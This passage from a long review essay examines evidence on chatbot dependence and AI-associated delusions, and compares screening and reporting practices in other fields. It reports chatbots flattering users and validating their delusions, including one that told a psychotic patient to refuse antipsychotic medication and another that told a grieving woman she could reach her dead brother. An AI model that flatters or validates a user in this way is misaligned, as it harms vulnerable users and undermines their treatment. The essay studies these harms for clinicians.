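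Surveys give far higher rates than any of these. In a study of Chinese adolescents that Vasiliu describes, 17% counted as dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later, though about a quarter of the participants had dropped out by then. In a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe, 33% showed addictive patterns. These rates are more than a hundred times OpenAI's, and much of the gap may come from the questionnaires. A test with 90% specificity would classify 10% of people as dependent in a population with no dependence. With the imaginary test above, an observed rate of 17% would correspond to a true rate of about 9%. Real questionnaires have no validated cut-off, so their error could be much larger.

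All this is a strong reason not to give every pupil a chatbot questionnaire, though not a reason to avoid ordinary interview questions such as those in the AWARE framework, which produce no score. Case-finding, or testing only people who already show signs of trouble, is also easier to justify. Among teenagers who have stopped sleeping and dropped their friends, the rate of dependence might be one in ten, which would be high enough to make a test worthwhile.

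### What 185 reports of harm can show

Delusions raise similar problems of definition. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, September 2026) presents the largest set of first-hand and family accounts so far. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, collected them through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable answers, 185 accounts remained, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

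Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each report and judged that 102 reports (55%) described delusions. In 50 of those, they judged that the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Grandiose beliefs were more common than persecutory ones, and the most frequent theme was that the AI was conscious. More than half of the reports mentioned social isolation, and four, all from other people, described a death by suicide.

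The 55% is a share of people who reported harm on a support group's website, so it doesn't measure how common delusions are among chatbot users, or even among those who were harmed. Someone who lost a month of sleep to a companion app and then recovered would probably not have filled in the form. The form for relatives also asked directly whether the person thought the AI was conscious and had withdrawn from others, which may help explain why both came up so often.

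The reports also cannot show what caused the delusions. Of the people who wrote about themselves, 55% reported an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. The form for relatives had no question about earlier diagnoses, so the 32% share across all 185 reports is probably too low. Most harms with a reported date began in mid-2025, soon after OpenAI admitted that an April update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The timing may be evidence that the product contributed, but Morrin and colleagues note that chatbot use was also growing quickly.

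Even the raters often disagreed about whether a report described a delusion. They gave the same answer in 71% of cases, and their kappa was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A third rater settled the disagreements. The accounts were short, and the raters couldn't ask how firmly someone held a belief, which is one thing that separates a delusion from an odd idea. A social worker who hears a client's theory about his chatbot from the client's wife is in much the same position.

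Morrin and colleagues present their findings as an early warning. The sample is useful for that purpose because clinicians can learn from it what such cases can look like and what to ask about.

### Why AI-associated psychosis is still only a description

Psychiatrists haven't agreed on what to call these cases. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that most involve delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thinking that often accompany them in psychosis, and that some people therefore prefer "AI-associated delusions". The word "associated" describes a link without asserting a cause.

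*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case that shows why that caution is necessary. A man in his thirties came to an emergency department with drug-induced manic psychosis after a week of increasingly disturbed behavior. A chatbot had backed up his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The drugs could explain the illness without the chatbot. The chatbot may still have strengthened his beliefs or made him harder to treat, but his doctors had no way to know how the week would have gone without it.

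In August, *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) still described the evidence as case reports and media accounts, citing a review that had found 26 apparent cases of psychosis during heavy chatbot use. Better evidence came in October, when *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reported a search of the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The search found 28 patients (0.013%) whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use, and another 28 whose delusions involved AI but who had no record of using a chatbot. A person can believe that an AI is controlling them without ever having talked to one, so a clinician who hears this belief has to find out whether the patient has used a chatbot.

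Bergson and colleagues then sorted the 28 chatbot cases using types that Torous and two colleagues had proposed. The chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and seemed to set off psychosis in a previously healthy person in only three. Most of the patients already had a diagnosis that fitted, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and eight had "unspecified psychosis". A separate diagnosis of AI psychosis would add little for the patients with schizophrenia, though their notes should mention the chatbot.

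Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use looked harmless. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Clinicians may also ask more about a patient's recent life during a first episode and so write down more about chatbots. The study can't separate these explanations. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody has clinically validated their categories.

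The Vanderbilt researchers also say that their rate agrees with OpenAI's figures for psychosis and mania, which were 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. This agreement means very little because the Vanderbilt rate counts patients at a single medical center over more than three years, while OpenAI's figures count users and messages in a week. The rate in the Danish records was about seven patients in 10,000, roughly five times the Vanderbilt rate, but the Danish team counted harm to any mental illness.

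A new diagnosis would need evidence that these patients differ from others with psychosis in how they become ill, how they recover or what helps them. Drug-induced psychosis offers a model, since clinicians look at whether the symptoms clear up once the drug is gone. Researchers could similarly test whether delusions fade faster in patients who stop using chatbots than in similar patients who carry on. Nobody appears to have done this systematically. Until someone does, clinicians can use "AI-associated psychosis" to tell a colleague what was going on around a patient's illness, but treatment should follow the diagnosis the patient would have had anyway.

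### What would settle it

The most useful study of dependence would compare questionnaire scores with interviews. Two clinicians would separately interview the same people, without seeing the scores, and decide whether each person met an agreed definition, perhaps Vasiliu's four criteria. If the clinicians often disagreed, the definition would not be ready, and no questionnaire could fix that. If they agreed, researchers could calculate the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity at each possible cut-off and choose one. They would also have to interview some low scorers, or they would miss people like Callum who say they can stop.

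Whom researchers interview matters almost as much. At OpenAI's rate, they would need about 33,000 ordinary users to find 50 affected ones, so it makes sense to begin in clinics. But they should interview patients in the order they arrive, because comparing obviously dependent patients with cheerful students would make almost any questionnaire look accurate.

Schools need their own studies because most existing scales are based on university students or adults. *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale* describes an early effort with Chinese school students. The researchers adapted a ten-item smartphone addiction scale by changing the wording from phones to AI, though they did not assume that the two problems are the same. Researchers still need to interview pupils like these and their teachers to learn whether the high scorers are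 in any difficulty.

Following users over time would help show whether dependence leads to harm or only accompanies it, but the few studies that have done this have had mixed results. Among the Chinese adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression, which suggests that dependence is more a symptom than a cause. Yet *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users of AI characters twice, links sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. The adolescents answered questions adapted from measures of smartphone addiction, while the companion study combined hours of use, the number of chatbots and how connected people felt to them, so both results could be right for different people.

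The other long studies don't resolve this. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects* is about engagement at work and also takes its items from a smartphone scale. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a 28-day trial that randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT, but many of the worrying cases took months to develop.

A better study would recruit a few hundred teenagers who already use companion apps, interview them to see who meets the definition of dependence, and then check on their sleep, schoolwork and friendships every three months for two years. If those who met the definition did worse than teenagers who didn't but were equally lonely and depressed at the start, advocates of restraint would have much less reason to call dependence a symptom of another problem. If they did no worse, trainers should stop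 teaching dependence as a problem in its own right and teach professionals to ask what the chatbot is helping the person cope with.

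## Does finding more cases help, and what can be offered?

A better definition would help professionals find more people like Callum, but finding them might not help them. Supporters of routine questions tend to assume it would. Advocates of restraint reply that a person who gets a label and no useful help could end up worse off. Nobody has tested whether finding more cases helps when the harm involves chatbots, but researchers have tested it for partner violence, suicide risk and child abuse, where the person in trouble often keeps quiet and a professional has to decide whether to look for the problem.

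### Asking every woman about partner violence

Doctors have long argued over whether to ask every woman about partner violence. This is the closest well-tested practice to asking every patient about chatbots. Cochrane's *Screening women for intimate partner violence in healthcare settings* covers 13 trials with 14,959 women in antenatal clinics, women's health services, emergency departments and primary care. Clinicians either questioned the women directly or saw their questionnaire results, and the comparison groups had usual care.

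Eight of the trials, with 10,074 women, measured how many abused women clinicians identified. Screening roughly tripled the odds of identifying a woman (odds ratio 2.95). If clinicians identified 5 women in every 100 under usual care, they would identify about 13 with screening. The gain looked largest in antenatal care, where the odds were 4.5 times as high, but that figure comes from only two trials with 663 women. Asking questions on a computer or on paper identified about as many abused women as asking in person, which is mildly encouraging for a clinic that wants to ask about chatbot use on its intake form.

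There is much less evidence about what happened to the women next. Only two trials counted referrals to support services in a comparable way, and their combined result (odds ratio 2.24, confidence interval 0.64 to 7.86) is consistent with anything from a modest fall to a very large rise in referrals. Two trials measured women's reports of later violence and found no reduction. One assessed their health and found no difference after 18 months. The trials reported no harm from the questions, but almost all measured harm only immediately afterwards.

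These results don't show that screening fails, because so few trials followed the women for long enough. But most of the trials took place in cities in rich countries, with laws against domestic violence and agencies to take referrals, and screening still found few women compared with the number who were probably being abused. Cochrane found too little evidence to recommend asking everyone. It suggests training staff to ask women who show signs of abuse or belong to high-risk groups, and then to respond supportively and help them plan for their safety. By that logic, Callum's therapist should ask about chatbots because he sleeps badly and has dropped his group, but needn't ask a client who came about a fear of flying.

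### Why American and British advice differs

By contrast, the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), which advises American clinicians on prevention, recommends screening all women of reproductive age for partner violence in *Intimate Partner Violence and Caregiver Abuse of Older or Vulnerable Adults* (2025). Its evidence review has the same gap, however. According to HealthDay (2025), the reviewers found three randomized trials that compared screening with no screening, and none showed a significant reduction in violence over three to 18 months.

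The USPSTF bases its recommendation on evidence that short questionnaires can detect abuse and that some kinds of support help abused women. It infers that screening leading to such support should help too. The support that worked in trials took several sessions and dealt with problems such as depression, parenting and money as well as the violence. All of those trials enrolled pregnant women or new mothers, and the panel extended the conclusion to other women of reproductive age. Brief counseling with a list of places to get help generally showed no benefit.

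British advisers want evidence for the whole sequence. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers on screening programs, has not recommended one for partner violence. But NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, tells trained staff in antenatal, mental health and some other services to ask about it routinely, even when they see no signs. The countries therefore differ less in practice than in their headline recommendations, since women in antenatal clinics in both London and Boston should be asked.

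The British caution suits chatbots better for now. Partner violence has several tested screening questionnaires and some forms of support that trials have shown to work, while chatbot dependence has neither. Most professionals today could offer a dependent user not much more than brief advice and a list of contacts, the kind of help that did little for abused women. More trials of partner violence screening could change the British view, but *Strategies for preventing gender‐based violence in healthcare services*, a March 2026 evidence review, still relies on the Cochrane conclusion.

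### Suicide risk in emergency departments

One large study, ED-SAFE, tested the effect of screening for suicide risk separately from the effect of helping patients at risk. *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population* (Miller, Camargo and colleagues, 2017) reports on the study, which took place in eight American emergency departments. Staff in each department first treated patients as usual, then screened every patient, and finally kept screening while adding help for those at risk.

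The help had three parts. A doctor assessed the patient's risk a second time. A nurse gave the patient a safety plan to fill in and information on where to get help. Over the next year, trained advisers, most of them psychologists, phoned the patient up to seven times, for 10 to 20 minutes each time. They talked about what raised the patient's risk, planned for bad days and encouraged the patient to go to treatment. If the patient named a partner or relative, the advisers could call that person too.

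The researchers followed 1,376 adults who had attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts in the week before their visit.

| | Usual care | Screening alone | Screening plus help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients followed | 497 | 377 | 502 |
| Attempted suicide within a year | 22.9% | 21.5% | 18.3% |
| Attempts per 100 patients | 45 | 44 | 31 |

Screening alone made almost no difference. When staff also provided help, about one fewer patient in every 22 attempted suicide. Edwin Boudreaux, one of the investigators, told UMass Medical School that an intervention has to accompany screening.

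That goes slightly beyond what the study shows. In all three phases, the researchers enrolled people whom staff had already identified as suicidal. They mostly did not follow patients whom only screening would find, such as a man who comes in with a broken wrist and admits to suicidal thoughts when a nurse asks. The study shows that screening did little for patients whose risk staff already knew about, but it can't show whether screening helps those whose risk would otherwise be missed, who are the reason for asking everyone.

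The evidence that the help works also has limits. The phases ran one after another, so something else could have changed in the meantime, although Miller and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients and found no sign of a trend. The reduction in total attempts was only just statistically significant. Deaths were too rare to compare, with two under usual care and three in the final phase.

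On the other hand, the help worked despite patchy delivery. Only 61% of patients in the final phase took at least one call. Of those who completed the first call, 37% said they had received a written safety plan. If only the people who took calls benefited, attempts among them fell by seven or eight percentage points, not the five shown in the table. Patients who didn't answer may also have benefited, because the advisers left messages and sent letters expressing concern.

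*Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* describes a later randomized trial in eight departments, in which more screening and safety planning for adults cut suicides and suicide-related visits by 43%. The trial supports doing both but doesn't show how much the screening added. The calls are the hardest part to keep up. *Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality* describes ED-SAFE as resource-intensive and difficult to sustain without research support.

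In the invented interview, Callum had once told the chatbot that he didn't want to wake up. If he tells his therapist this, she can help him whatever she thinks about chatbots, by assessing his risk, writing a safety plan with him and phoning him for ten minutes in the weeks when they don't meet.

### When more people have to report child abuse

For teachers and social workers, finding a case often means reporting it to someone else. In Western Australia, the number of confirmed cases of child sexual abuse roughly doubled after the state required certain professionals to report their suspicions. The outcome was different in Pennsylvania, which already had such a duty and widened it.

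Jerry Sandusky, a university football coach, abused boys for years while officials who knew of allegations failed to act. In response, Pennsylvania changed its law in 2014 to require many more people to report suspected abuse, broaden the definition of abuse and raise the penalties for failing to report. ProPublica and NBC News compared the five years before the changes with the five years after. The number of children investigated for possible abuse or serious neglect rose by 72%, to nearly 200,000. Investigators confirmed about 6,000 more cases than before, but dismissed roughly nine in ten of all the cases they investigated.

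The results for sexual abuse, which had prompted the law, were worse. Investigations rose from 29,766 children to 42,366, but the number of confirmed victims barely changed, from 10,410 to 10,399, so the confirmed share fell from 35% to 25%.

The legislature had not paid for the extra work. In early 2015, by the state's estimate, four in ten callers to the abuse hotline gave up while on hold. Some professionals who got through admitted they didn't think the child was in danger and were calling because of the new penalties. A state legislator who helped write the law defends it by pointing to the 6,000 additional children, who might otherwise have had no help. Critics reply that nobody has shown children are safer. Deaths and near-deaths from abuse doubled between 2014 and 2021, but better record-keeping and the fentanyl epidemic may explain much of the increase.

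A report can also hurt the family. ProPublica describes April Lee, a mother of three in Philadelphia who confided in a doctor that she was struggling after a rape. She suspects that someone at the clinic called the hotline, probably hoping to get her help. The city took her children, and it took her about five years to get them back.

*Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) compared states using data on 204,414 children. States that require every adult to report had no higher rates of reports or confirmed cases than other states, and their investigators were less likely to confirm any given report. Raz, in *Preventing Child Abuse*, reports that some professional groups made fewer reports in those states. One possible reason is that people feel less responsible when everyone else has the same duty.

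Other analyses reached different results, some of which conflict with each other. *Mandated Reporting Policies and the Accurate Detection of Child Maltreatment* (Rosenberg, Williams and Martinez, 2024) found more reports and more confirmed cases in states where every adult must report. A year later, using a different statistical model, Rosenberg and colleagues found no direct link between such laws and the number of reports or confirmed cases. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine State Child Maltreatment Policies* (Luo, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) found the fewest confirmed cases in states with the strictest reporting duties. This might be because strict duties protect children, but those states also make the most use of "alternative response", which deals with low-risk families without a formal investigation and so without confirming a case. A comparison of states in a single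 year can't separate the two explanations.

The Australian and Pennsylvanian results may differ because a first reporting duty covers teachers and doctors, who see children every day, while a wider one adds people who see less and are more afraid of the penalty. Reports are also harder to get right when the harm is vague. In Child Trends' *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024), investigators in states with universal duties were less likely to confirm reports of neglect alone than reports of other abuse. Neglect is a pattern, it overlaps with poverty, and careful people can disagree about it. Chatbot dependence has the same difficulties, and a duty to report it to a state agency would probably lead to reports on many pupils who are just tired.

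Reporting can also discourage people from talking. *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion*, an article on psychotherapy and the law, cites American studies in which people who knew that a professional had to report were less likely to disclose abuse or suicidal thoughts. When Callum's teacher warns him that she may have to pass on what he says, he will probably mind less if it would go to a safeguarding lead down the corridor than to a government investigator.

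### What a professional can offer

Therapists are better placed than teachers to address chatbot use themselves, but there is little evidence on what to do. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose structured limits on chatbot use, restored sleep, less drug and alcohol use and more human support. They would also involve families in safety planning and teach them early warning signs, such as withdrawal and changes of mood. Most of this package, which they call "pragmatic harm reduction", is ordinary good care for someone who is becoming unwell, and nobody has tested the package in a trial.

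Shah and Morrin's case of the man with drug-induced manic psychosis is the most detailed account of treatment. After taking psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms), ketamine and cocaine, he had slept about five hours in six nights and was using ChatGPT to make sense of the experience. He later gave his doctors the transcript. The chatbot had told him to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan, but it had also told him he was "not broken" and was "expanding". It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and he refused the drug in the emergency department, citing the chatbot's advice.

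Doctors judged that he lacked the capacity to decide about admission and detained him under mental health law. His family restricted his access to his laptop, and staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine, and he was given sleeping tablets, psychology sessions, music therapy and some teaching about the limits of health advice from AI. Within two weeks he was sleeping normally and his grandiose ideas were fading. He relapsed into a milder elevated mood and stopped the olanzapine against advice, but his symptoms cleared during a six-week voluntary stay in a private hospital.

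Nobody can say how much the chatbot ban contributed, because he stopped taking recreational drugs, slept, took medication and lost access to ChatGPT at about the same time. The ban did make practical sense, since the chatbot was arguing against his treatment. His own account supports that view, as he wrote that he had become dependent on its feedback and had ignored his family, friends and doctors.

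Shah and Morrin point out that the ban also limited the patient's right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights. They thought it justified because he lacked the capacity to make decisions about chatbot use, and because the ban was temporary and under review. After he went home, it stayed in his care plan with his consent. A hospital could reasonably impose a similar ban on an acutely psychotic patient under the same conditions.

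None of those conditions applies to Callum. He isn't psychotic, and nothing suggests that he can't make decisions about his own evenings. A sudden ban might also hurt him, given how teenagers reacted when Character.AI ended its open-ended chats for minors. A gradual reduction that he agrees to seems safer, though no study has compared the two.

The table sets out what each proposal rests on. The "single case" is the one that Shah and Morrin describe.

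| What a professional can offer | What it rests on |
| --- | --- |
| Agreed limits on chatbot use | Reviewers' proposals, with no trial |
| Restored sleep | The single case, plus long experience of treating mania and insomnia |
| More human contact | Reviewers' proposals, with no trial in chatbot users |
| No chatbot access during acute psychosis | The single case, in which several treatments began at once |
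| Involving the family | The single case and reviewers' proposals, plus long use in the care of psychosis |
| Treating the underlying condition | Trials in conditions such as mania and depression, not in people harmed through chatbots |
| Safety plan and follow-up calls for suicide risk | ED-SAFE and later studies, none of them about chatbots |

The best-supported forms of help have the least to do with chatbots. A therapist who has never heard of a companion app already knows how to treat depression, help someone sleep and plan for a suicidal crisis. But she may not know that an app is keeping her patient awake or telling him to stop his tablets, and she can find out by asking. Since no special treatment for chatbot users exists, this is the better reason to ask about chatbots.

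With Callum, she could start with an experiment in which he picks a time to close the app, perhaps midnight, and notes for two weeks how he slept and felt. If he sleeps more and feels no worse, he has a reason to carry on. If he can't do it, they will both have reason to doubt his repeated claim that he can stop whenever he likes. Meanwhile, she can keep treating his grief, look for another bereavement group and, if he agrees, explain to his mother what to watch for.

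His teacher and the social worker can't treat him, but human contact is the easiest thing in the table for them to provide without waiting for anyone. His teacher might give him a reason to eat lunch with others. The social worker sees the family at home and could help his mother find something to do with him in the evenings, when he opens the app.

### Following 100 people from question to help

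This invented example illustrates where more asking would help and where it wouldn't. Suppose 100 people harmed by chatbots each see a professional during a year. Of those asked, 30% disclose the problem, and the professional judges 70% of those disclosures correctly. A quarter of the people who reach help get better because of it.

The share who reach help depends on whether there is an agreed referral pathway, and the table assumes 10% without one and 50% with one. This gives 7 and 35 referrals per 100 disclosures, close to the 5 and 35 in the IRIS trial of help for abused women.

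| | Now | Ask everyone | Add a referral pathway | Do both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmed people | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Professional asks | 20 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Person discloses | 6 | 30 | 6 | 30 |
| Professional judges correctly | 4.2 | 21 | 4.2 | 21 |
| Person reaches help | 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 10.5 |
| Person improves because of it | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.6 |

On these assumptions, asking everyone and adding a pathway would each multiply the number of people helped by five, but either change alone would still help only about one affected person in 200. Doing both would help about five times as many. Asking everyone takes more work than adding a pathway, though. If one patient in 20 is affected, the 100 affected people are among 2,000 patients, and asking all of them means 1,600 more conversations a year than now. Adding the pathway alone means finding help for two people.

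Services can also run out of room. Doing both would send ten or eleven people for help each year. If the service had room for only five, just over one would improve, and further asking would mostly lengthen the queue, as it did on Pennsylvania's hotline. Some places would go to people who weren't affected, because any method of finding cases, including questionnaires, produces false alarms. Staff could still do some good by choosing the five who need help most.

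The last row matters most and is the least certain, because nobody has measured how much help benefits chatbot users. A quarter is an optimistic guess. The help given in ED-SAFE prevented a suicide attempt in about one patient in 22, and if help for chatbot users worked at that rate, doing both would benefit about one harmed person in 200. If the help did nothing, every figure in the row would be zero, however many people the professionals asked. People found only by asking everyone may also be less unwell than those who come forward, and so have less to gain.

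Fewer people drop out before treatment when the professional who identifies the problem can also treat it. If a therapist asked every client and treated the 21 she identified correctly, instead of referring them, about five would improve on the same assumptions, twice as many as in the last column. Routine inquiry therefore makes most sense in a clinic that already treats sleep problems, grief and depression, and least sense in a school that could offer only a place on a waiting list.

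## Can new knowledge reach practitioners quickly and still be right?

Clinicians who already treat grief and poor sleep still have to learn what chatbots can do to their patients, and three years ago nobody had documented a case. Supporters of training want to pass on new findings as soon as researchers have them. Advocates of restraint reply that early knowledge of a new harm is often wrong, and that a mistake is hard to correct once ten thousand clinicians have been taught it. The idea that chatbots can reinforce delusions is a good test because its history is short enough to follow from the start.

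### How the idea of chatbot delusions spread

| Date | Step | What it added | Error it could carry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2023 | Søren Dinesen Østergaard's editorial | A reason to expect the harm, and a group at risk | Readers could take its imagined patients for real ones |
| May to August 2025 | Press accounts | Real people and parts of their chats | Dramatic cases with little medical history |
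| From late 2025 | Clinicians' case reports | Examination, diagnosis and fuller chat logs | Doctors could blame the chatbot for what drugs or lost sleep had done |
| March 2026 | Review of 36 press-reported cases | A count of what the press had covered | Readers could take the count for a rate |
| Mostly 2026 | Advice on what to ask patients | Something for a clinician to do | Weak evidence can look firm once it becomes a rule |

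Østergaard, the psychiatrist whose team later searched Danish patient records for mentions of chatbots, began with a guess that talking to something that seems alive, but that the user knows is a machine, might trigger psychosis in predisposed people, especially if it agreed with far-fetched ideas. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) describes how he illustrated the risk with invented examples, such as a person who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot. In *Chatbots and delusions* (2025), Østergaard describes his concern at that time as "merely based on speculation".

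Few people read the editorial until newspapers reported cases. Dolan reports that its monthly views rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. In June the New York Times published an account of several people's experiences, which The Star reprinted as *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025). Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before he asked it about the theory that reality is a simulation. According to Dolan, he was soon talking to it for up to 16 hours a day, and it allegedly assured him that he could fly if he completely believed he could.

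Reporters could show readers what a chatbot had written, but they usually couldn't take a psychiatric history. Others also introduced small mistakes when retelling the stories. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* dates a Rolling Stone article about a man with fatal delusions to June 2024, but the article appeared in June 2025. The wrong date puts the case before the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and so would seem to rule out any role for the update.

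Østergaard called for clinicians to write up cases themselves, with patients' consent. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) was one of the first such reports. It describes a 26-year-old medical professional who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT. She had no history of psychosis, but she took a prescribed stimulant and had just gone 36 hours without proper sleep. Her doctors read her chat logs and found that the chatbot had warned her it could never replace her brother. Later that night, it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy.

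Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot clearly helped her delusions form. They also list other possible causes, which few press accounts did, and note that a second episode three months later arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement.

The press sometimes found what clinicians had missed. In 2025 a Danish man in his twenties entered a psychiatric ward convinced that he could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. He mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department, but nobody asked him more about it. About six months after he went home, he read a newspaper article on chatbot delusions whose writer had looked for Danish cases and found none. He contacted the journalist, and his psychiatrist then read the full chat log and saw how grandiose the delusions had been. His doctors settled on a diagnosis of mania with psychotic symptoms.

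That case is harder than most to attribute to other causes, because the man took no drugs, had no personal or family history of mental illness and generally slept about eight hours a night. His doctors believe ChatGPT contributed, though they can't know what would have happened without it. He was under great strain, because both his parents had recently become seriously ill and he had a thesis to finish. One follow-up question in the emergency department would have given his doctors the same information half a year earlier.

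### How a newspaper story became a clinical case

Errors also grew as papers cited one another. *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) says that AI psychosis was "first described in 2023" and cites Østergaard's editorial, which described no patient. The patient in *Machine Madness* was a 41-year-old man who used cannabis and anabolic steroids, slept very little and worked long hours with AI. The paper describes no conversation in which a chatbot encouraged his beliefs.

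The Wall Street Journal's story about the 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself went from newspaper report to clinical evidence in less than a year, without any doctor adding an examination. Augustin (2025) retold it in October 2025 in *KI-assoziierte Psychose*, a German paper about the "first cases", and credited the newspaper. He had not examined the man, though a psychiatrist had reviewed the chat transcripts. In July 2026 the review *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* listed Augustin's paper as a "case-based clinical report".

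That review reports 35 clinical cases, but one is a survey of 1,004 Chinese students, another is an opinion article, and a third is a review of 36 cases from the press, which may include the same 56-year-old. Its table labels the types of evidence, so a careful reader can tell them apart, but a trainer who copies "35 clinical cases" onto a slide probably won't make those distinctions.

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviews press cases from 71 articles. Of the 61 articles with a classifiable outcome, 35 reported a death by suicide and only 12 a psychiatric hospitalization. Only one of 61 articles relied mainly on police or medical documents, and four of 71 mentioned any other explanation for what had happened. Where the researchers recorded legal action, 42 of 45 articles mentioned a lawsuit, so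 lawyers probably influenced which cases reporters heard about.

The articles also date from September 2025 to January 2026. The main wave of stories about delusions came earlier, so the review misses it and is mostly about suicide. Chung and colleagues say that they studied how the press portrays harm and could not estimate how common it is. For both reasons, the review can't support claims about how often delusions occur.

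Advice to clinicians followed quickly. In June 2026, Olisaeloka and colleagues recommended that clinicians ask patients what they use the chatbot for, how much they trust it and think of it as human, and whether they use it most when they can't sleep, are intoxicated or are under acute stress. But the evidence was still thin. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, published in August, covered 119 articles. Only seven dealt with AI psychosis, and six of those were conceptual.

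The safest advice to spread early is advice that would do little harm if the research behind it turned out to be wrong. Even weak evidence can justify asking patients about their chatbot use. If the whole theory of chatbot delusions proved false, a doctor who had asked patients about late nights with ChatGPT would have lost a few minutes and learned something about their sleep. Advising every patient with a history of psychosis to give up chatbots would do more harm if it were wrong, because some of them find chatbots useful.

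### Where the 17 years come from

Critics of slow progress often say that research takes an average of 17 years to reach practice. *How long does biomedical research take?* traces the figure to three estimates that measured different but overlapping parts of the process and matched partly by coincidence.

The best known of the three examined nine medical procedures, such as flu vaccination and mammography. For each, the researchers used the year of the landmark trial and how widely doctors used the procedure in the late 1990s to estimate how fast its use had grown. The average was about 3.2 percentage points a year, and at that rate it takes 15.6 years to reach 50%. Adding about 1.4 years to write up and publish the original research gives 17 years.

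The 50% target was arbitrary, and a target of 80% would have given about 26 years. The average also combines very different rates of adoption. Mammography had reached 70% of the people who should have it since a 1982 trial, while clot-dissolving treatment had reached only 20% since a 1971 trial.

Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, found 23 papers that quantified the delay between research and practice. Few could be compared, because they measured different things from different starting points. Morris and colleagues concluded that the figures were of limited use to anyone trying to shorten the delay.

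The estimate fits chatbot harms badly because it measures the spread of treatments that a trial has already shown to work, and nobody has run a landmark trial of anything for chatbot users. A doctor can also act on a warning the same afternoon, without the new equipment or change in insurance coverage that a treatment may require. Published lists of questions appeared less than three years after Østergaard's guess and about one year after the first wave of press stories.

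Medicine can also move fast when it has to. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, written in 2020, discussed how vaccines might go from research to use in 17 months instead of 17 years. Britain approved one that December, about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. But researchers had been working on that type of vaccine and on related viruses for years, and there is no such groundwork for chatbots.

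### The vaping outbreak of 2019

The US response to lung injuries among people who vaped is a better precedent for a new hazard. In July 2019 doctors at a children's hospital in Wisconsin told the state health department that several previously healthy teenagers had severe lung damage and that all had vaped. Wisconsin and Illinois started looking for more cases. On 30 August the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, sent clinicians a health alert. By then states had reported 215 possible cases.

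In the alert, the CDC asked doctors to question patients with unexplained breathing trouble about vaping, to report suspected cases and, where possible, to keep the device and liquid for testing. A week later investigators published a working case definition. Patients counted as confirmed cases if they had vaped in the 90 days before falling ill, had shadows on a lung scan, had tested negative for infection and had no other plausible diagnosis. If doctors couldn't rule out infection but didn't think it was the whole explanation, the case was "probable".

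While the cause was still unknown, the CDC suggested that people consider giving up all e-cigarettes. In November its scientists reported finding vitamin E acetate, an oil that some sellers used to dilute cannabis liquids, in lung fluid from all 29 patients they tested. A larger comparison in December found it in 48 of 51 patients and in none of 99 healthy people. In January 2020 the CDC dropped the broad suggestion and concentrated on cannabis products from informal sources.

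By February 2020 the outbreak had hospitalized or killed more than 2,800 people, 68 of whom died. Admissions had peaked in September, soon after the alert, but they may have fallen more because sellers changed their recipes than because of anything doctors did. Critics argue that the early advice led many people to think ordinary nicotine vapes had caused the outbreak, which gave smokers a reason not to switch to them. But the most important advice, not to buy products off the street, was in the first alert.

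### What made speed possible

A handful of cases of the vaping illness was enough to alarm doctors because a hospital hardly ever sees several previously healthy teenagers with failing lungs in one month. Psychiatric wards, however, admit people with delusions every week, so one more patient who talks about AI doesn't look like the start of an outbreak.

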